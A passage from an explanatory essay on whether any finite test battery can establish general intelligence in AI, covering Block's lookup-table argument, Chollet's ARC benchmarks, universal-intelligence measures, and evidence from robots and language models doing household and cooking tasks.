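- With enough training, developers can reach a high level of skill at any task they know about, so skill at listed tasks is a poor guide to intelligence.
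- Nobody agrees on the full set of tasks that a battery should represent, so nobody can draw a fair sample from it.

Solving one of these problems may not help with another. For example, keeping the tasks secret makes it much harder to record answers in advance but doesn't show which tasks to include.

### Machines that look up their answers

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes described two ways to tell a human-shaped machine from a person. First, the machine could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it would fail at some actions, even if it did many others as well as people or better. Descartes called reason "an universal instrument" that works on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to have enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.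 Doing one thing very well proved little, since a clock of wheels and weights already measured time better than people could.

Descartes assumed that nobody could build in a separate response for every situation. The philosopher Ned Block asked what would follow if somebody could. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacks the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The argument runs as follows:

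1. Take every conversation that people could type in an hour. There are only so many words and so much time, so the number of conversations is enormous but finite.
2. Keep the conversations in which one party's replies all make sense. In principle, a very large team of programmers could list them, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. Store the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.
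4. This machine replies sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge types.
5. But it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine produces its replies.

Block denies that the same reasoning would make every machine unintelligent just because people design them all. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, he argues, the intelligence it shows is its own. The lookup machine produces a clever pun only because a programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

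Block extends the argument to robots, so adding physical tasks to the test doesn't help. A camera with a fixed number of pixels can take only a finite number of different pictures, so a robot with such a camera can receive only a finite number of picture sequences in an evening. Programmers could in principle record the right movement for each sequence, and the robot would then cook dinner in any kitchen without working anything out.

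The philosopher Daniel Dennett's reply is that nobody could build a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up stored answers. In *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985, he defended the test by arguing that the number of possible conversations grows explosively with their length. A machine that can answer whatever an unpredictable judge asks must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers.

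Block had anticipated this objection and estimated that an hour's test would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is about what the word "intelligence" means. Both can be right, since Block's machine shows that passing a test can't be the definition of intelligence, while Dennett's reply is about the machines people might have to test. McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot made a point similar to Dennett's. They argued that Turing needed a test that works in the real world, where Block's machine doesn't exist.

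In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how short the test could be. He started from a generous estimate that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. The number of possible conversations doubles with each extra bit of information they contain, so a store of that size could cover conversations of only about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. If the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, which take less than five minutes to say.

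McDermott also questions whether the lookup machine would have to be unintelligent. Engineers might start with a program that models a human mind and automatically convert it into a huge table, replacing each calculation with its result, so no programmer would have thought of the replies. If the original program was intelligent, it isn't obvious that the table has lost that intelligence. This weakens Block's fifth step, but testers can rely on the physical limit whether or not McDermott is right.

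The physical limit on storage rules out memorized answers only if the judge could ask almost anything. As Shieber notes, the storage needed for every possible question grows exponentially with the length of the test, but the storage needed for a known set of questions grows only in proportion to the size of the set. The MMLU exam in the Metaculus battery has about 14,000 test questions with four options each. Once those questions are published, a machine could store the whole answer key at two bits per question, or about 3.5 kilobytes, roughly a page of text.

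Questions can also be predictable without being public. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical inspector who tests a school's pupils on 18th-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas, and finds them brilliant. The inspector then learns that the principal expected those questions and that the pupils have studied nothing else for three years. They did learn the material, but the inspector can no longer judge their general education from their answers.

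### Skill that practice can buy

Those pupils are not lookup machines. They could probably answer new questions about Mozart, much as a robot that has rehearsed pasta a million times could probably cope with a slightly different pan. The AI researcher François Chollet built a theory of intelligence around this kind of case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A test of intelligence should therefore measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The theory uses four terms:

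| Term | Meaning | In a cooking test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The range of tasks that the measurement covers | Any ordinary meal in any home kitchen |
| Priors | What the system knows before it starts to learn | Built-in recipes and facts about hobs |
| Experience | The practice and data it gets while learning | Hours of rehearsal |
| Generalisation difficulty | How far the test goes beyond what the practice prepared it for | A hob unlike any it has used |

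Leaving out some weights and averages, Chollet's measure for a single task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is its average over all the tasks in the scope. Suppose two robots learn to cook the same meal equally well, in equally unfamiliar kitchens. Both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 180 units of practice and the other needs 30. We divide by 200 for the first and by 50 for the second, so the second robot scores four times as high.

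The units are made up, and real ones are hard to find. Chollet's full definition uses the length of the shortest computer program for a task, which nobody can calculate in general. So Chollet also designed a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

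The scope is narrow, since every task is a grid puzzle. The priors are meant to be things nearly everyone knows, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Experience with each rule is limited to a few examples, and the hidden puzzles use rules the developers have not seen, which raises the generalisation difficulty.

People find the puzzles fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two people solved each one that the designers kept. This shows that people can solve each puzzle without special training, but not that a typical person could solve them all.

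The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based environments that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, recorded the median number of actions among those who completed it. The benchmark scores AI systems against that median, so a system that finishes a level only after long trial and error gets little credit.

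Early results were dismal. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* page shows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
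| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In July, GPT-5.6 had almost mastered both sets of grid puzzles but could hardly play the games. Anyone who had treated the puzzles as a complete test of learning ability would have badly overestimated the model. Two months later, GPT-6 had almost mastered the games as well.

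That result depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% in a standard setup, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It reached 99.9% in a second setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. In the second setup, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

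The games measure only part of what Chollet had in mind. The score counts a model's actions within a game, but not the vast amount of text, code and other data it learned from beforehand. A developer could also train a model on thousands of similar games. People bring a lifetime of experience to the test, and nobody has a good way to compare that experience with a model's training.

Learning efficiency may be the wrong thing to measure. If AGI means AI whose abilities are about as broad as a human's, then a system that learned slowly and at enormous cost might still qualify once it had learned everything. Chollet's supporters can answer that "everything" includes tasks nobody has thought of yet, which developers can't train a system for in advance. This answer is persuasive, but it shows only that the system must be able to learn new tasks at an acceptable speed, not that it must learn as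 efficiently as a person.

ARC Prize doesn't call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. It said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. Someone who thinks no fixed list is enough should expect to need new tests, though critics could complain that the designers keep moving the target.

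### No population to sample from

A system that learned every new game quickly might still be bad at comforting a child or running a meeting. To say how general it is, testers need to know the range of tasks it should handle. They can sample jobs from an occupation list and kitchens from an address register, but they have no complete list of the uses of intelligence to sample from.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to get round this by including every possible environment. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined a system's intelligence as

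Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbols mean:

- π (pi) is the agent, the system whose intelligence we want to measure.
- μ (mu) is one environment, which gives the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
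- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, a single number for the agent's intelligence.

An agent with an expected reward of 0.5 in a 10-bit environment therefore adds 0.5/1,024 to its total score. Simple environments count most, but an agent needs to do well in many of them to get a high total.

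Nobody can calculate this total exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each. A shorter candidate may run for years, and there is no general way to tell whether it will eventually produce the right output or run forever.

The weights also depend on which programming language is used to measure program length, and that choice is arbitrary. Suppose that in one language a board game takes 100 bits and a simulated kitchen takes 120. The game then counts about a million times (2²⁰) as much as the kitchen. A different language might have a short built-in command for kitchens and reverse the two lengths. Under the first language, an agent that plays well but can't cook would score higher than one that cooks well but can't play, and under the second it would score lower.

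Changing the programming language provably alters any program's length by no more than a fixed amount, but a difference of 20 bits changes a task's weight about a millionfold. In practice, Legg and Hutter had replaced the choice of tasks with a choice of programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is entirely subjective.

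Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem in a less mathematical form. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, compares them to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but Grover finds a door there marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper's examples include ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress in vision or language understanding in general. But any dataset is finite and reflects the time, place and purposes of the people who made it. The paper recommends using benchmarks to test specific, clearly defined abilities instead.

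Knowing how tasks relate to one another would help. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues contrast AI with aircraft design. An engineer who changes the wind speed in a simulation understands what that change means for the plane, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what makes one task harder than another or similar to it, so they choose tasks case by case. Thórisson and colleagues want to describe tasks by measurable properties, such as the time and energy they take. These descriptions could show that two tasks are nearly the same, or that a test battery has a large gap, but they would not show how important it is to fill that gap.

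### What 300 passes would establish

Suppose testers do have a list and draw 300 tasks from it at random, and the system completes every one. A system that would fail 1% of the whole list would have only about a 4.9% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰), so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The upper limit at this confidence is roughly three divided by the number of tasks, so showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 passes without a failure.

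This holds only for the list they sampled. If that list covers 40% of the tasks that matter, and the system can do none of the others, it would still pass the same 300 tasks, but its overall failure rate would be at least 60%. Even within the list, a low failure rate can hide a complete inability. A system could fail every task that involves reading a clock if such tasks make up less than 1% of the list.

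So a finite test cannot prove generality, but it can give evidence of it. Critics sometimes make the much stronger claim that it gives no evidence, which doesn't follow. Shieber compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, a procedure in computer science in which someone asks random questions until the chance of being fooled is tiny. A machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than 75 out of 100 random ones. Such a score is therefore evidence of generality, though not a proof in the ordinary sense.

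A pass is stronger evidence of general intelligence when systems without it rarely pass. Suppose one candidate system in ten is generally intelligent, and such systems pass the test 90% of the time. If other systems pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a candidate is generally intelligent from 10% to 67%. If the questions have leaked and the other systems also pass 90% of the time, the probability stays at 10%. A battery of tasks with poor coverage has the same effect as a leak, because narrow systems can pass it.

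### Secret tasks, generated tasks and tasks chosen by judges

Secrecy is the simplest way to keep unprepared systems from passing. The 135 environments in ARC-AGI-3 are split into public, semi-private and fully private sets, according to ddxgz, so developers can see what the games are like without seeing all of them. But secret tasks are hard for outsiders to check. Shieber compares this to a rigged demonstration, in which the person asking the questions sticks to topics the machine can handle. The transcript looks as impressive as an honest one, and only the questioner knows the questions were chosen unfairly. Tasks also become less secret with use, since testing a model on a company's own servers means sending the tasks there.

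Generating tasks automatically avoids the need to keep a fixed set secret. Thórisson and colleagues want software that produces variants of a task while controlling how similar they are, and the Tong test's software already builds new household scenes. A generator with 20 hobs, 50 sets of pans, 100 recipes and ten kinds of interruption could produce a million different dinners, too many to rehearse one by one. But a robot could learn the hobs, pans, recipes and interruptions separately and then be ready for most of the dinners. The generator still draws on a fixed list of components, and a robot that has mastered them may be unable to cook on a wood-burning stove if the list doesn't include one.

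Andrew Ng (2026), a co-founder of Google Brain, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

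Ng objects that AI teams end up tuning their models to published test sets, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set measures only a narrow part of intelligence. The new test protects well against memorized answers and partly against skill gained by training for the task beforehand, because the candidate has to learn the job during the test. For full protection, the developers would also have to stop changing the system before the judge picks the job. Otherwise they could prepare it for the kinds of jobs judges tend to pick.

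Testers could calculate a failure rate from the 300 random tasks but not from tasks chosen by a judge, which aren't a random sample. However, a judge who notices a weakness can pursue it. A system that forgets its training overnight might pass a hundred short random tasks but would struggle on its second morning at the call centre. Testers could use random tasks to estimate how often the system fails and judges to look for kinds of work it can't do at all.

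Ng doesn't say how many judges or jobs a pass would require, and one good week in a call centre would show very little about whether a system could do accounting. Each extra job also adds days of testing and requires another skilled professional for comparison. Like Barnett's two-hour Turing test, Ng's test can't check physical skills, because everything happens through a computer.

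## What robots and language models have done in real kitchens

When a robot fails at a cooking task, having a person operate the same robot can show whether its body or its software is at fault. If the person can cook the dish, the body is good enough. Most trials that allow this comparison suggest the software is at fault. Success is harder to interpret, because engineers usually give the robot many examples of the task first, and what it learns from them may not help it with other tasks.

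### The coffee test so far

No robot is known to have met all of Wozniak's conditions for the coffee test, but several have met some of them.

In January 2024 the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot, Figure 01, making coffee. The robot put a pod into a machine, closed the lid and pressed a button. Figure had trained the robot for that job, and the machine was right in front of it, so it didn't have to find anything.

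A team in Edinburgh built ELLMER, a robot arm that had to search for a mug before making coffee. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), the arm worked out how to open drawers with mechanisms it had never encountered. It then mixed coffee from a jar with water from a kettle, and it could adapt if someone bumped the mug. But the arm can't walk into a house or find the kitchen, and the announcement doesn't include a success rate.

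Sunday Robotics' wheeled robot, Memo, made an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. TechSpot describes it filling the filter holder with ground coffee and tamping it, which takes more delicate handling than using a pod. Memo began by taking up its position at the counter, so this didn't test whether it could find its way around a stranger's house.

A demonstration video leaves out most of what a tester needs to know, including how often the robot succeeds. If a robot succeeds one time in five, a crew that films ten attempts has about an 89% chance of getting at least one success to publish (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Even if the company made only one attempt and published it, that success rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence.

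Robot videos can also hide human help. *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's (2026) review of the evidence on robots for Epoch AI, notes that people had already peeled and cut the ingredients in demonstrations of Zippy, a pair of robot arms that cooks meat for professional chefs. A robot that the company 1X showed watering plants did not appear to be acting autonomously. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a robot can handle new objects or rooms unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

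Long, uninterrupted runs are more informative. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. This is strong evidence that the robot can fold napkins reliably, but little evidence that it can fold shirts.

### Robots in homes they had not seen

The best evidence that robots can work in unfamiliar homes comes from the company Physical Intelligence. It trained a model called π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, then used it to control a robot tidying bedrooms in other homes. The robot put clothes in laundry baskets and made beds, and it performed almost as well as with a model trained in the test homes. The robot often failed on the first try, but the small gap between the two models suggests that the unfamiliar rooms were not the main reason.

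Physical Intelligence's robots moved dirty dishes to the sink and wiped kitchen surfaces. The company says some of these demonstrations were in homes the robots hadn't seen before, but it doesn't say this about washing a greasy pan. Rivière and Denain point out that a new house may be easier for a robot than a familiar dishwasher that is nearly full or a plate with dried food on it, and nobody had tested either of those.

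Cooking was much further behind. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain put it in the lowest of their five categories, "early research stage". Robots had made an omelette, a peanut butter sandwich and a pan of shrimp. Apart from specialised kitchen machines, none had made pasta or a salad, and none had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on skills it already had.

The roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of household challenges for robots in September 2025, including making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a key in a lock and washing a greasy pan. He thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Robots completed nearly all the challenges within three months, which Holson says in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* was about 15 months sooner than he had expected. His second set of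 challenges includes cooking an egg.

In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence's robots did many of the tasks in the first set. On average, they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. The hardware made two of the hardest tasks impossible, however well the robot planned, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

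On the other tasks, earlier training on robot data made a large difference. The company collected less than nine hours of examples for most of these tasks, but it started from a model already trained on many other robot tasks. A standard model trained on language and images, without that earlier robot training, completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way on average. Its training data presumably included descriptions of peanut butter sandwiches, but it couldn't spread the peanut butter. This is roughly what supporters of the embodiment thesis would expect of motor skills.

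Poor sensors were less of a limitation than expected. The robots learned to turn a key without force sensors, although Holson had called this "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing".

### BEHAVIOR-1K and its simulated homes

Trials in real homes are slow and hard to compare, so many researchers use BEHAVIOR-1K, a Stanford simulation of 1,000 household activities. Its designers chose the activities based on a survey of what people wanted robots to do for them. The simulator has 50 scenes and about 10,000 objects. A competition based on it, the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025), used 50 of the activities in its first year and 100 in its second.

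A wheeled robot with two arms and three cameras does the chores. Each task has a list of goal conditions. For a made-up baking task, the four conditions might be that the pie is cooked, the pie is on the table, the oven is off and the oven door is closed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains that the robot gets full marks if it meets every condition within the time limit. Otherwise, its "Q-score" is the fraction it met, so a robot that only fails to close the oven door gets 0.75, but the attempt doesn't count as a success.

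| Entry | Tasks | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 12.4% | 0.26 |
| 2025 second place | 50 | 11.4% | 0.25 |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 48.2% | 0.68 |
| 2026 second place | 100 | 41.2% | 0.62 |

The 2025 figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 figures come from a Chinese news report, 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), and from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* by the second-place team, He, Ye and colleagues (2026). All the figures are for hidden test runs. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids teams to repeat a run and submit the best result, as they could for a demonstration video.

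The robot was the same in both years, so better hardware can't explain why the winning success rate quadrupled. People had also operated this robot to record 200 examples of each task, so it is physically capable of all 100 tasks. The organisers shortened the time limit from twice the average time people took to one and a half times that average.

The main reason for the improvement probably isn't that the new tasks were easier, though they may have been. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that succeeded in 41.4% of 500 public test runs on the original 50 tasks, compared with 14.4% on the public runs for the best entry in 2025.

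The Robot Learning Collective, which won in 2025, listed several difficulties unrelated to grip. Many moments in a task look alike, so a robot without a memory may not know what to do next. For example, a closed microwave can look the same before and after the food has been in it. The training examples also showed only successful attempts, so none showed how to recover from a mistake.

The 2026 winner, a team from Huawei, used an AI programming agent to work on such problems. The agent writes a control program, runs it, and checks the program's log against a video of the run. For example, the log may record a successful grasp while the video shows the cup still on the table. The agent then changes the program and tries again, sometimes with corrections from people. This process improves the programs without changing the underlying AI models.

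The competition uses only seven scenes, and the entrants have 1,950 hours of human examples of the exact tasks, so a success rate of 48% does not mean that the robot could do half the chores in a stranger's house. Performance varies greatly from dish to dish. The system that succeeded in 41.4% of runs on the original tasks also cooked a brisket and a frozen pie in seven runs out of ten each, but never managed the Brussels sprouts.

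Robots may come to need fewer examples. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), AI agents got pictures of a completed task but no record of the movements, which they had 128 practice runs to work out. On six tasks that most earlier entrants had failed, their average Q-score was 46.5%, with scores on individual tasks ranging from 9% to 100%. This is better evidence of the ability to learn than the same score after 200 demonstrations would be, although a guest in someone else's kitchen gets far fewer than 128 practice runs.

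### Language models with the movement taken care of

Another way to separate planning from manipulation is to have a language model direct a body that already moves well, so that poor manipulation can't explain the model's failures.

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to help when someone asked it to pass the butter. Separate software drove the robot. The model could take photographs, look at a map, choose where to go and exchange messages with people. It had to find its way around, make sensible assumptions and notice social cues, but never had to pick anything up.

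The best models scored 40%. People who steered the same robot from a computer, with the same controls and limited view, averaged 95%, so the gap must come from how the models interpreted what they saw and decided what to do. The models had most trouble with spatial plans that took several steps and with understanding what people wanted.

In an informal trial the same year, a person in London did the physical work of making a cup of coffee, sending phone photographs of a flat to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and following its directions. By one count, Claude made three mistakes that needed human intervention. It mistook cocoa powder for instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee was right next to it. It never asked to see the counter where the kettle was, and decided to boil the water in a saucepan instead. When it was time to light the stove, it was wrong about which burner the pan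 was on.

These were failures of perception and planning, since the person had no trouble with the movements. A human guide might have made some of these mistakes too, because occasional photographs show less than looking around a room does, but nobody tested a human on the same job with the same photographs.

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in a simulated home on eight tasks based on abilities that children develop before age six. A model could pick up a cup with a single command, and it received a list of the names, colours and positions of the objects in view, so the simulation handled the grasping and much of the perception.

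The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 24.5 out of 100. The models did fairly well at choosing a gift (top score 69) and counting objects (top score 54), but badly at spatial tasks.

| Task | Best score of the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Choosing a gift | 69 |
| Counting objects | 54 |
| Setting a table | 29 |
| Tidying a room | 23 |
| Building with blocks | 13 |
| Doing a jigsaw | 8 |
| Working out what buttons do | 5 |

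GPT-5 averaged 21.5, although it already scored full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks's test. It could answer hard written questions but was poor at arranging things in a room, even when it did not have to control finger movements.

### How the failures changed in 2026

The best models of 2026 are much better at seeing and planning than earlier models, so a larger share of their failures involves touch, force and checking whether an action worked.

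The coffee trial gives anecdotal evidence of some of this. Other people repeated it with newer models in their own kitchens. GPT-5.5 guided one of them to a cup of coffee in about six minutes, and its only clear mistake was not saying to open the kettle before filling it. In a different kitchen, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed. At one point Claude told the person that the espresso machine was broken, when in fact Claude had mistaken another button for the power switch. One run per kitchen is not enough to rank the models. GPT-5.5's run also relaxed the most important condition of the coffee test, because a person did everything that a robot would have had to do.

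OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm directly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) uses RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot arms, to compare it with models built specifically for robots. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging digits to make the largest number | 68.7 | 10.4 |
| Stacking blocks | 88.1 | 26.5 |
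| Folding clothes | 76.4 | 57.5 |
| Fastening screws | 36.4 | 40.2 |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| Making toast | 0.5 | 12.7 |
| Inserting tubes | 6.0 | 71.7 |

The specialised systems could insert a tube but mostly couldn't work out the largest number, and GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. A kitchen test that recorded only passes and failures would make them look equally incompetent.

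GPT-6 Astra may be capable of pouring and inserting despite its low scores on those tasks. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model studied recorded demonstrations and wrote notes for itself, then had up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rate on RoboDojo reached 81.9%, roughly three times its rate at the normal limit. The extra steps helped because the model could often notice a failed action and try something else. The robot arms were the same throughout, so many of the earlier failures came from running out of attempts.

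When the same researchers tried the model on eight real robot set-ups, it could no longer take extra steps to raise its success rate, because of safety, wear on the machinery and the need to act in time. It was good at picking things up from a table but worse at handling soft objects, making precise contact and completing long tasks. In a separate household trial without demonstrations, it failed to keep track of side effects, such as a refrigerator it had left open. The simulated world also kept running while the model was processing. Such delays matter in cooking, because an egg that looks nearly done when a robot takes the picture may be burnt by the time it moves the pan.

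These failures don't fit neatly under either "mind" or "machinery". Forgetting the refrigerator is a failure of memory that better hands wouldn't prevent. Slow thinking is partly a matter of computing speed, but a cook who needs a minute to decide whether the garlic is burning will decide too late to save it. Cooking is a good test for this weakness because, unlike most written exams, it penalises a model for taking a few minutes to think.

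The computation is also expensive. He and colleagues report that a system based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 37% of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took more than 70 million tokens (the small chunks of text and other data that models process) and more than 400 minutes per task, while a person operating the robot takes about six minutes. At the GPT-6 Astra researchers' rough price of a dollar per million tokens, each task cost at least $70.

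*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the newest test of this kind, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. For each task, a model had five practice runs and then attempted ten new scenes, keeping only its own notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

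GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model that took the test could walk the robot to a goal without knocking anything over. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 runs, and no laundry stayed in the washing machine.

Models that can work out a sum and then move the right beads fail at handling a shirt. The simulated humanoid's hands may explain part of this failure, and having people operate the same humanoid would show how much. Other robots have done better at these chores after training on many examples. Figure's humanoid has loaded and unloaded a real dishwasher, although Rivière and Denain note that it handled only the larger items and that Figure hadn't shown it working in a new kitchen.

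A model's performance also depends on how detailed its commands have to be. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave language models several levels of control over robots, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. The GPT-6 Astra researchers found that their model did worse when it had to set the angle of each joint than when it could specify where the hand should go. Testers can compare results from the two kinds of command to locate a weakness. A model that fails with both probably has a poor plan, while one that fails only with joint angles probably has a good plan and poor motor control.

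Anthropic found a similar split with a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the programming tasks the people had completed less than a year earlier, but it still struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely.

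## Whether success on listed tasks predicts success on others

Nobody can list every task that a generally intelligent system should be able to do, so an AGI test battery relies on the assumption that success on the listed tasks predicts success on others. Employers rely on a similar assumption. An accounting firm may ask an applicant to balance a set of books, but it won't test whether they can find the lift, recognise a stapler or remember their manager's name the next day.

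### Why short tests work for people

Spearman found that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. The general factor, usually written *g*, summarises this correlation as one number per person. In a broad set of tests, *g* typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ).

Suppose *g* accounts for 45% of the variance in each of two tests, and nothing else connects them. Their scores then correlate at 0.45. Someone who does better than 98% of people on one test will, on average, do better than about 82% on the other, but still has roughly a one in six chance of scoring below average on it. The combined score on ten such tests correlates with the score on an eleventh at about 0.63. A short battery is therefore useful for ranking people, but its predictions are far from certain.

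Nobody tests whether accountants can recognise a stapler, because nearly every adult can. The correlation doesn't explain this omission, since it describes differences between people. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that employers can take basic perception, reasoning and communication for granted, so they look for skills that set applicants apart. Nobody can take those basic abilities for granted in AI systems. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks's test and none for storing new memories, which would be an extraordinary combination in a healthy adult.

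### One factor across many models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a counterpart of *g* in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a strong general factor fitted the scores. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much the models had learned.

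Ho and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and put models and benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, then estimated those numbers from published scores. In simplified form,

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C is capability, D is difficulty, α controls how steeply the score rises with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1.5, the same model scores about 82% on a benchmark one unit easier and 18% on one that is a unit harder. This lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test.

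The method works best when the same benchmarks are hard for all models, because one number can't describe two systems with opposite strengths. On the robot-arm benchmark RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra was good at arranging digits and very bad at inserting tubes, while the specialised robot systems were the other way round. A scale that rates either task as harder will be wrong for GPT-6 Astra or for the specialised systems.

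The factor may also reflect differences in scale rather than a general ability. A model trained with ten times as much computing power and data as an earlier one will probably do better at both law and physics, even if the two subjects share no underlying ability. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children aged four to twelve because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

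Statisticians can check for this by estimating the correlation among models with equal training compute. Suppose scores in law and physics correlate at 0.85 across a hundred models, and each correlates at 0.9 with the logarithm of training compute. If the relationships are linear, the correlation that remains is

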